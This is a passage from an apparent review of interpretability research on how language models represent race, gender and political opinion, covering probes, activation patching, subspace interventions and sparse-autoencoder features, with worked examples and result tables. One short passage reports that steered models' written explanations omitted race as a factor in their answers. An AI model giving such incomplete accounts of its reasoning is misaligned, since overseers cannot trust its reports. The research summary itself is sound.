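| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 24 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Many heads in layers 10 to 20 reached a correlation of about 0.8. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, a check similar to a control task, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

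These correlations don't show that the models represent fine differences in ideology. A probe that detected only party membership would reach a rank correlation of about 0.87 if the two parties were equal in size and did not overlap on the scale. The models may also have memorised facts about individual politicians. The last column of the table is better evidence for a general left–right direction. Without further training, the same probes predicted human analysts' ratings of the slant of 400 news outlets when the researchers put the outlets' names in a similar prompt.

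Steering the models by adding the probes' weights to the heads' activations also shifted the political slant of their essays on issues such as immigration and abortion. The correlation between steering strength and how conservative the essay sounded was 0.607 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering the early and middle layers worked, while steering from the middle to the last layers had almost no effect, even though Vicuna's most predictive head was in layer 24 of 32.

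A single left–right direction may also combine opinions that do not belong together. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of France's National Front, which people often call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. The researchers trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social opinions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The best probes averaged 92% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy began to rise at the fifth layer.

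A single left–right probe did almost as well on similar statements but lost accuracy on statements from political questionnaires, where the separate probes stayed accurate. Hu and colleagues also computed directions using principal components. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality (left-leaning) and civil authority (right-leaning) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. A probe in an early layer could therefore confuse positions that are distinct in later layers.

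### The opinions of demographic groups

When the prompt already names a group, a probe can test what the model associates with that group, and surveys provide a standard for comparison. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) describes how to turn survey answers into an opinion distribution, which is the share of a group's respondents who chose each answer, weighted where necessary to correct the sample. If 70% of a group favours a policy and 30% opposes it, the distribution is (0.7, 0.3).

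In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict such distributions for 22 demographic groups. The probes' predictions were 52–66% closer to the survey answers than the models' own output probabilities were. The improvement was similar to that from further training of the model, but took almost 300 times less compute. According to an online summary of the paper, the models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and the probes' performance rose mainly at about layers 10 to 15.

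Jahanparast and colleagues trace the gap to the model's final step, which converts the residual stream into probabilities. In their account, the information reaches this step, but the probabilities don't reflect it well. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, to find features in attention heads that respond to particular groups. Changing these features made the model's answers more or less like that group's.

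Comparing a probe's predictions with the model's answers is uneven, because only the probe is trained on real survey answers. A probe could do much better just by learning that people usually split between answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) trained a probe on one attention head of Mistral-7B. Its predictions were 21–31% closer to survey results than the model's answers were, but they recovered almost nothing of how the groups ranked on individual questions. A probe can therefore be closer to the survey on average without having found what distinguishes one group's opinions from another's.

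### Whether sensitive attributes lie along straight lines

Kim and colleagues found that non-linear probes did little better than linear ones, but they studied only one political scale with one kind of prompt. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer ran a broader test in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), using eight datasets covering gender, ethnicity and other identities. They used models of up to 7 billion parameters, from BERT to Llama, and OpenAI's text-embedding models. They averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens in each text, then compared a linear probe with one that had a hidden layer.

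The linear probe was better overall, but by a margin too small to matter. The non-linear probe did better on Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments, and on tweets labelled for African American English, although many probes failed to train on the tweets. It also did better on certain models, including Llama 3.2 1B, but not consistently on other models from the same families.

A non-linear probe might outperform a linear one by fitting quirks in how people labelled a dataset. Schröder and colleagues checked this by training probes on one dataset and testing them on others. Non-linear probes trained on Jigsaw kept their advantage on the other datasets, which suggests that they had learned something general. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as two comparable datasets of hateful posts, so smaller datasets may have too few examples to reveal non-linear patterns. In most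 other cases, the two kinds of probe performed about equally or the results were mixed.

Scores differed far more between datasets than between probes. Schröder and colleagues scored each probe from 0 to 1 on how many of the texts it flagged were correct and how many of the relevant texts it found. Linear probes scored close to 1 on biographies whose gender labels came from the pronouns in the text. On the two datasets of hateful posts, where the probes had to identify which group a post attacked, they scored between 0.08 and 0.31, and adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped. The language model's last layer may not represent the target of an attack clearly, or the human annotators may have labelled the posts inconsistently. Either way, the near-perfect scores on pronouns and stated identities do not extend to subtler cues.

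## Swapping activations to find where an attribute acts

Patching tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, then copies an activation from one run into the other to see whether the output changes. If copying an activation from the run on Jamal's application into the run on Greg's changes the hiring decision, that activation carries something that affects the decision.

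### The nurse and the man

Patching in language models goes back largely to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), a study of gender stereotypes. They borrowed the idea from research on medical treatments. A drug can affect a patient's health directly, but it can also cause a headache that leads the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head like the aspirin, as a step between a change in the input and a change in the output.

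They gave the model sentences such as "The nurse said that" and measured

y = p(he) / p(she)

In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

Anyone can measure the total effect without opening the model. To find how much of it passes through one neuron, the researcher saves the neuron's value from "The man said that" and inserts it while the model processes "The nurse said that". The indirect effect is

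indirect effect = y(nurse, with the neuron's value from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

For instance, if the inserted value raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.5. The direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, which changes the word to "man" but holds the neuron at its value for "nurse".

Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 occupations to make the 2,873 sentences of the Professions dataset. The total effect averaged 112 in GPT-2 small and only 0.12 in a copy with random parameters, so the stereotypes came from training. The neurons with the strongest indirect effects were in the initial word vectors and the first layer. This is partly expected, because replacing the initial vector of "nurse" with that of "man" is almost the same as changing the word.

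To test attention heads, the researchers used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Heads in the middle layers had the most effect, and patching 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

Ten heads can match the whole model partly because many of the others reduce the stereotyping. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Professions dataset again, with newer models that include small Llama and Qwen ones, and reports that about half of the heads or neurons raise the bias measure and the rest lower it. The stereotype also varies between models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), the most likely pronoun for an accountant, an architect or a baker was "he" in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "they" in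 a 70-billion-parameter one and "she" in OLMo 7B. Researchers therefore have to measure each model's bias before trying to locate it.

### What a successful patch proves

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish evidence that an activation is sufficient for an output from evidence that it is necessary. Suppose a model outputs "she" after "nurse" and "he" after "man". An activation is sufficient if copying it from the "man" run into the "nurse" run produces "he". It is necessary if replacing it in the "man" run with its value from the "nurse" run makes "he" disappear.

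An activation can pass one test and fail the other. When two heads pass on the same information, overwriting one may not change the output, because the other still supplies that information. When the output depends on two heads together, inserting the right value into only one may also leave it unchanged.

A patch also carries over every difference between the two texts. For example, "nurse" and "man" differ in gender, but "nurse" is also an occupation. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts a researcher has tested.

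### A patient's gender in OLMo-7B

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for representations of patients' gender and race inside OLMo-7B-Instruct. They asked the model to describe an invented patient with a given illness, including demographic details and medical history. In its descriptions, 98% of patients with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis were women, well above the real proportions.

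The researchers then ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved what the MLP block added at the word "Male" in each layer. They inserted this output at one token and one layer of the request for a patient description, and repeated the test across tokens and layers. They scored each attempt with

rewrite score = (p*(Male) − p(Male)) / (1 − p(Male))

Here p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* is the probability after it. A score of 1 means the patch made "Male" certain, and 0 means it left the probability unchanged. A patch that raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.55 would score 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.5.

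Averaged over six illnesses, the score was highest for the MLP output in layer 18, at the last token of the illness's name. For some illnesses, such as rheumatoid arthritis, an earlier token worked better, perhaps because the model can identify the illness before the name ends.

Without scaling, however, the patch from "Male" did not change the gender of patients with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis. When Ahsan and colleagues multiplied the inserted output by 2 or more, every patient became male. In one example, Ms Sarah Johnson, aged 42, became Mr John Smith, aged 45, and kept the same three diagnoses. The text stayed fluent, as measured by how well a second model could predict it.

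The patch changes the patient's gender only when it is doubled, which weakens the claim that the gender is located in layer 18. At natural strength, the patch already replaces everything the MLP block would have added at that token, and the patient is still a woman. Other layers or tokens must therefore be enough to make the patient female. The doubled patch is strong enough to override them, but that is little evidence of how the model normally determines the patient's gender.

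One patch worked without amplification. The model made only 8% of patients with colon cancer female, but the share rose to 96% when the researchers inserted the MLP output from a request about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. This is better evidence for layer 18 because the patch didn't need to be amplified and the two requests differed only in the illness.

When the researchers scaled up a patch from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer, it also made patients male, and it changed pronouns outside medicine too. They gave the model sentences from Professions about 28 stereotypically female occupations and kept the 46 sentences that it continued with a female pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scale of 5, then tested the other 26. The pronoun changed in 25 of them. For example, "The nurse was fired because she" became "The nurse was fired because he". The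 last one changed at a scale of 7. The model thus seems to represent the maleness implied by an illness in a form it can also use to choose pronouns for nurses and secretaries. But an activation at five times its normal size is far from what the model usually processes, and the experiment used only one model.

### Race and other identities

Ahsan and colleagues had less success changing a patient's race than gender. OLMo described 69% of patients with sarcoidosis as Black and 74% of patients with hepatitis B as Asian. Patching in activations for other races had the largest effects at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer changed race less often than it had changed gender, even with scaling. Patching up to eleven neighbouring layers together worked best. Although patching more layers would be expected to have a larger effect anyway, gender had needed only one, so race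 does appear to be spread across more layers.

They also used patching to assign a race to real patients. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time they patched the residual stream at the last token, at twice its natural strength. On average, the model judged patients to be at risk 8.25 percentage points more often after a patch from "Black" than after one from "White", with a spread of 5.8 points across four wordings of the question. The gap was 4.3 points when the prompt stated the patient's race instead, so the doubled patch may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on race.

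In smaller models, early MLP blocks and middle attention heads seem to play different roles in processing a persona. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to answer exam questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student". In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the first MLP block at the identity word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every word. Attention layers 9 to 11 mattered most, and five heads in those layers and layer 13 gave extra weight to words for racial identities. These results trace where the model processes the identity word, but they don't establish a stereotype about ability, because the researchers patched only on questions that one persona got right and the other got wrong, and they found no clear pattern in how racial personas affected the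 answers overall.

Large effects from patching early layers can also be misleading. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patches activations between prompts phrased in ways associated with women and with men, and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. The shift was largest in layers 0 to 7, at 6.4 to 6.6 on the paper's scale, but was still 5.4 at layer 22 of 28. If a patch replaces the activations for a whole prompt in an early layer, the model more or less processes the other prompt from there on, so a large shift doesn't show that gendered phrasing is stored in that layer.

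Patching at natural strength can show how little an identity affects the answers. Robbani found that a probe on one head in Mistral-7B came closer to survey results than the model's own answers did, and also tested whether the model used that head. Even replacing the whole description of a group in the prompt changed the predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their total error, so patching had only a small effect to recover. Copying one to three heads had no effect. When Robbani copied all 32 heads of layer 11 at the identity word, only one of six pairs of attributes, race with political ideology, showed an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For that pair, copying the heads recovered 42% of the effect of changing the prompt.

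Head 16 of layer 11, which Robbani had probed, reflected real differences of opinion between groups for all six pairs. Patching this head alone never reliably moved the answers towards the target group, and for race with religion it moved them away from it.

Sun and colleagues used patching to find out whether "black" and "white" meant races or colours in their word-pairing prompts. They inserted the activations of these words into a second prompt, which asked what a masked word referred to and offered "race" and "color" as answers. Their score is the increase in the probability of "color" minus the increase for "race", averaged over layers. In the aligned Llama 3 8B, the ambiguous words scored 0.188, almost the same as words that the prompt explicitly called colours (0.189). Names that suggest race scored −0.345. The model before alignment scored close to zero on all three, so alignment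 seems to have shifted the ambiguous words towards the colour meaning. The test cannot detect other meanings because it offers only two answers.

### Swapping part of an activation

Patching a whole head or layer moves everything it contains, including the applicant's grades as well as the name. Distributed alignment search instead looks for a subspace that carries one attribute and swaps only that part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a tiny network that should answer yes only when two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons are

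neuron 1 = 0.94 × (input 1) − 0.34 × (input 2)

neuron 2 = 0.34 × (input 1) + 0.94 × (input 2)

and it answers yes if they add up to more than 1.8.

| Inputs or patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0 and 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | no |
| Inputs 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | yes |
| Copy neuron 1 from the second row into the first | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | no |
| Rotate, copy input 1, rotate back | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | yes |

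The third row shows an ordinary patch. It should turn the first input from 0 into 1 and produce a yes, but it fails because both neurons mix the two inputs. Rotating the pair of numbers by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so each number corresponds to one input. The researcher can then copy just the first input and rotate back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a transformed basis, meaning along new axes.

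No one knows the right rotation for a real language model in advance, so a program learns it by making many small adjustments, each bringing the output after the swap closer to the one the researcher wants.

### A race subspace in admissions decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025) applied this method to university admissions and hiring in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. Most of their results concern Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model with 18 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. Each admissions prompt gave an applicant's name, grade average, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and the model had to answer yes or no. The names came from four lists of 100, one each for Asian, Black, Latino and White names.

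The prompt to be changed is the target, t, and the prompt that supplies the new name is the source, s. With H for the activation at one layer and token, the swap is

H(t)′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the race subspace, and P⊥ keeps everything else. In the invented example of Jamal and Greg, the subspace is a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). The activation for Greg's first application, (4, −1), is at 1.6 along this direction, and the one for Jamal's first application, (3, 7), is at 7.4. The swap moves Greg's activation by 5.8 along the direction, to (7.48, 3.64), so that it is also at 7.4. Its component at right angles to the direction stays at 3.8.

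To train the subspace, Nguyen and Tan first ran Gemma on the target's qualifications with the source's name, which gave the decision that a perfect swap should produce. The program then adjusted the subspace so that the model's output after the swap matched this decision as often as possible. Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the two agree:

interchange accuracy = (pairs where the swap gives the same decision as changing the name) / (all pairs)

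The researchers balanced the pairs so that the correct decision was sometimes the original one and sometimes the opposite. A swap with no effect should therefore score around 50%, and the earliest layers scored roughly that. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy rose from about 54% at layer 5 to 85% at layer 10. In hiring, accuracy peaked at 84% at layer 12. At the last token of the name, accuracy reached only 66%, possibly because names of different lengths misaligned the tokens between prompts. Llama 3.2 3B was harder to analyse, with a best accuracy of about 72%.

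Nguyen and Tan then used the subspace to reduce bias. To measure bias, they paired each set of qualifications with a name from each of the four groups and computed the standard deviation of the model's four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Their BiasScore is the average of these standard deviations, multiplied by 100. Equal treatment gives 0, and a model that always accepted two groups and rejected the other two would score the maximum of 50.

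The main test replaced each applicant's position in the race subspace with the average over a batch of applicants of all races. Other tests removed the subspace, averaged the whole activation, or removed a random subspace of the same size. The table gives the results for admissions at layer 10.

| Intervention | BiasScore | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
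| None | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Average within race subspace | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Remove race subspace | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Average whole activation | 11.94 | 56.50% | 48.00% | 52.50% | 61.25% |
| Remove random subspace | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging within the subspace cut the BiasScore by more than half, mostly because Gemma accepted more Black and Latino applicants. A low BiasScore can be misleading, though, because a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score, as in the last row. Some written instructions also made Gemma reject every applicant, including one to disregard affirmative action. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its BiasScore to 19.60.

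Averaging worked less well elsewhere. In hiring, it lowered Gemma's score from 8.55 to 5.31, but removing the subspace made Gemma reject everyone. For Llama, averaging lowered the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised the hiring score from 26.79 to 37.84. Llama had hired 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of White applicants; after averaging, it hired about 20% of Asian applicants and 85% of White applicants.

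### Transfer to other prompts

If the subspace represented race in general, it should work wherever race affects Gemma's decisions. Nguyen and Tan took a layer-11 subspace trained on admissions and applied it to hiring, to admissions prompts with a bulleted profile, and to admissions prompts that stated the applicant's race. Each cell below gives the BiasScore, followed by the average acceptance rate across the four groups.

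| New setting | No intervention | Average within race subspace | Average whole activation | Remove random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 (65.6%) | 2.67 (69.8%) | 20.67 (27.5%) | 3.95 (71.3%) |
| Bulleted profile | 9.50 (40.9%) | 3.11 (3.8%) | 15.19 (33.2%) | 6.52 (63.9%) |
| Race stated | 22.32 (53.6%) | 4.83 (74.1%) | 5.05 (69.8%) | 23.03 (48.4%) |

The intervention transferred to hiring, where it greatly lowered the BiasScore and barely changed the acceptance rate. But removing a random subspace worked almost as well, so the improvement is less specific to race than it first seems. With the bulleted profile, the score fell only because Gemma rejected about 96% of applicants. Besides changing the layout, the bulleted prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of the original 1%.

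When the prompt stated race, averaging within the subspace did no better than averaging the whole activation. Gemma had favoured White applicants when given names alone, but in this setting it accepted 18.75% of them and at least 57% of every other group. A stated race and a name that suggests one may therefore affect the decision through different parts of the activation, just as different cues for the same group can produce opposite gaps in a model's answers.

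The reverse transfers had different results. A subspace trained on bulleted profiles lowered bias on the original prompts from 10.94 to 6.44 and left the acceptance rate almost unchanged. Nguyen and Tan call this asymmetry puzzling. A subspace trained on hiring lowered bias in admissions from 11.91 to 8.32, although its interchange accuracy there was close to chance. Reducing bias is evidently an easier test than swapping race correctly, since disrupting part of what the model uses may be enough. Karvonen and Marks report better transfer with directions they found by a simpler method.

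### What it means to locate race in 500 dimensions

The race subspace in Gemma has 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions, almost a quarter, so it locates race only very loosely. The average activations of four racial groups are four points, which can be told apart in at most three dimensions. Individual names and contexts may need more, but most of the 500 dimensions probably carry other information as well. That would fit the failed tests, since averaging within the subspace could also blur information about an applicant's grades, and the model could then easily end up rejecting everyone.

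Nguyen and Tan chose 500 as the size of the subspace because it gave the best debiasing, so the number doesn't measure how much of Gemma's activation space represents race. They found that smaller subspaces interfered less with the rest of the activation but needed more training examples. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of distributed alignment search that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, though the learned size would still depend on the task and the training data.

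Choosing 500 dimensions out of 2,048 also means setting 500 × 1,548, or 774,000, independent numbers, and the training program had 2,000 examples to set them with. The 85% accuracy comes from separate test pairs, so training did more than fit the examples it used. But a search over so many numbers can still find a subspace that changes the model's decision even though the model doesn't normally use it. Researchers have shown this illusion in other patching experiments.

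The subspace may not represent race specifically. The training compares decisions made with different names and does not use race labels, so the subspace could capture anything about a name that changes Gemma's answer, including gender, social class or how favourable the name is. It does not appear to hold the finished decision. Copying the source's whole activation would carry over the source's decision, including the effect of the source's grades, and this matched the correct answers less often than the subspace swap did at every university tested.

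High interchange accuracy is only informative if the researcher limits which transformations the search can use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed nonlinear transformations instead of rotations and reached 100% accuracy on a grammatical task in untrained language models with random parameters. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted search can match any network to any procedure. Nguyen and Tan searched only linear subspaces, so this result does not invalidate theirs, but their 85% accuracy is evidence about how Gemma represents race only if we assume that the representation is linear.

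## Sparse features and neurons linked to demographic groups

Nguyen and Tan's race subspace takes up almost a quarter of Gemma 2B's activation space, so it probably encodes much besides race. Other researchers look for smaller units, such as single neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing that a person can recognise, such as mentions of African American identity.

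### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder first computes a value for every feature from the activation h, then rebuilds the activation from those values:

z = ReLU(E h + c)

ĥ = W z + b

E and W are tables of weights, and c and b are lists of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has one value for each feature, and a feature is active, or fires, when its value is above zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation ĥ is therefore b plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value.

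Training adjusts the weights on a very large number of activations to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second grows with the values of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activation less accurate. Newer sparse autoencoders often use a different penalty or replace ReLU with another function.

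Suppose an activation is (7, 1) and only two features are active, each with a value of 5. The first responds to mentions of Black identity and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The second responds to lung disease and has the direction (0.8, −0.6). If b is zero, the sum is (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1). Ablation sets the first feature's value to zero, which leaves (4, −3). Steering might instead double the first feature's value, which gives (10, 5).

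Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels for race or gender. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to, so they may find associations they weren't looking for. But its reconstruction of the model's activations is never exact, and the part that the features miss may also contain information about race or gender.

### Where a feature fires and what it does

An early test showed that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict its effect on the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics from the millions they had found, and added each feature's direction to the residual stream at various strengths. Steering between −5 and 5 on their scale did little harm to the model's general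 knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that range.

One feature fired on discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature did not obviously fire on texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views moved answers about immigration by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs moved them by only 3.9. Strengthening either the feature for neutrality or the one for balanced views tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested.

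*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of steering the gender bias feature. Without steering, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with both "he" and "she". At a steering strength of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that most nurses have been women. At 12, it went off topic and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching. A higher bias score may therefore partly reflect the model repeatedly bringing up gender. Ordinary prompts had side effects too, as instructions about abortion also shifted the model's answers on immigration.

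Researchers now choose features in two main ways. The first is correlation: they look for features whose values rise and fall with a label such as "Black" across many texts. The second is attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributes to the output. The quantity to estimate is

effect = log p(answer) − log p(answer, with the feature set to 0)

Measuring this separately for every feature would take many thousands of runs. Researchers instead use integrated gradients. They raise the features from zero to their actual values in steps, measure at each step how fast the output changes with each feature, and average the results:

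attribution = (feature's value) × (average change in the output per unit of the feature)

If a feature has a value of 4 and each unit adds an average of 0.3 to the log probability of "White", its attribution is 1.2. Setting the feature to zero should then cut the probability of "White" to about 30% of what it was.

The two methods can select different features. A feature that fires on the name "Jamal" may correlate closely with race but have no effect on a hiring decision. Another may raise the probability of "White" after every word in a list.

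### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for features that correlate with patients' race in two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used hospital discharge summaries for adults who described themselves as Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. For each summary, they recorded the highest value each of about 16,000 features in a middle layer reached on any token. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these values and selected the feature with the largest weight.

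In both models, this feature fires on "Black" and "African American". It also fires on conditions relatively common among Black patients, such as, in the smaller model, gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). More troublingly, it fires on incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

The feature predicts a patient's race only moderately well. Its AUROC is 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. AUROC here is the probability that the feature is higher on a random Black patient's summary than on a random White patient's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Explicit mentions of race could account for much of the result. If one in six patients in the sample were Black and nearly all the mentions concerned them, a feature that fired only on those mentions would score about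 0.63.

Ahsan and Wallace then steered the models with this feature to see whether it affects what they write. They increased its value by a fraction of the highest value that any feature had at that point:

new value = old value + α × (highest value of any feature)

They set α to 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one, and rebuilt the activation from the changed values. For each of 500 accounts of hospital stays, the models answered whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for "white" changed the share by −0.01 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one.

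The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the prompt told the models to begin the answer with "Race:" and the patient's race. After steering, the smaller model always wrote that the patient was Black, and the larger one did so 78% of the time. Because a model's earlier words influence its later ones, the feature may have changed only the first line, and the words "African American" may then have led to the judgement of belligerence. That would still be a racial stereotype, but it would not show that the feature itself links Black patients to violence. Repeating the test without the "Race:" line would help to separate the two explanations.

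The researchers also chose α by testing a range of strengths on 100 other accounts and dividing the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text was. This rule favours strengths that produce many "yes" answers. The comparison with "white" is also uneven, because Ahsan and Wallace used features from later layers for "white" after finding that those in the middle layers also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell".

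None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason for the answer, even though steering had changed only the race feature. The written reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments also left out the influence of race.

### Removing the feature from medical tasks

If the feature carries a stereotype, ablating it should make the model's answers less stereotyped. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients. They asked the model for 500 short descriptions of a patient with a given condition, choosing conditions that strongly activated the feature. The table shows the share of patients who were Black.

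| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction in all three cases. Fibroids and gestational hypertension really are more common among Black women, so a lower share of Black patients is not necessarily more accurate, but 99% for fibroids is clearly too high.

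The results were much weaker on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models accounts of real hospital stays, with "African-American" or "white" added, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. In another task, they asked whether to give a patient pain medication. They then compared the models' preference for "yes" over "no" between the two versions of each case. Describing the patient as Black multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.67 in the fibroids task, where the gap was widest.

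This time they ablated every feature related to race or ethnicity they could identify, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap shrank slightly for fibroids and gestational hypertension and did not change in the other three tests. For fibroids, the odds ratio fell only to about 1.58. Ablating race features in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

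Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and more mixed with medical concepts in realistic tasks. The position of the ablation could also matter, because they removed features only from the middle layer onwards, and earlier layers may already have passed on the patient's race in other forms. Patching in OLMo had shown effects of race as early as layer 4.

### Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition

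A model that could no longer recognise what a name suggests about race would be less useful for some legitimate tasks, such as investigating discrimination. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablation can remove stereotypes about jobs and leave this ability intact. They gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model lists of eight names or jobs and told it to write a label after each. For names, the label was a race or gender, and the researchers counted correct answers. For jobs, no race or gender is correct, so they measured how unevenly the model used the labels:

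KL = Σ P(label) × log [P(label) / R(label)]

P is the share of the model's answers with each label, and R is the share the researchers consider fair. For race and gender, R gives every label an equal share. The reported values imply that the logarithms are base 2. With four race labels, a model that labelled every engineer "Asian" would score 2 for that job, one that split its answers evenly between "Asian" and "White" would score 1, and one that used all four labels equally would score 0.

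Shan and Mueller selected the 100 features in each layer with the highest attribution and the 100 with the highest correlation. They ablated each set in turn, as well as the features in both. The table shows the results for race.

| Task used to find features | Features ablated | Correct race for names | Racial skew for jobs (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
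| Names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Names | In both sets | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Jobs | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Jobs | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Ablating the attribution features for names gave the best result, reducing the racial skew for jobs by 34.2% and lowering accuracy on names by 2.1% of its original value. Ablating either set of correlation features made the model's job labels more skewed, and ablating the set found with jobs also cut accuracy on names to 81.1%. For gender, ablating the attribution features for names reduced the skew by only 6.1% and raised accuracy slightly.

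The change in skew also varied widely between jobs. With the race features ablated, the skew fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers but rose by 0.36 for janitors. These figures are rough because each job appeared in only about eight lists.

The results for education were the opposite. The model had to assign each job a level of education, and R came from US statistics on workers' qualifications. Ablating the attribution features raised the score by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969, because the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for almost every job. The share of answers giving teachers a bachelor's degree rose from 75% to 100%. Ablating the correlation features lowered the score by 30.7%, but it also made the answers for lawyers less accurate. The share giving them a doctorate fell from 100% to 43%, although nearly all American lawyers hold a professional doctorate in law.

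Shan and Mueller draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They write that stereotypes and recognition are "mechanistically independent", since ablation reduced stereotypes and largely spared recognition. They also describe racial bias as "deeply entangled" with the recognition of race. The second description better fits one of their results, that the features whose ablation most reduced stereotypes about jobs were the ones that helped the model label names. Recognition may have survived because other features supply the same information, so high accuracy after ablation shows that the model can label names without those features, but not that the two tasks use separate mechanisms.

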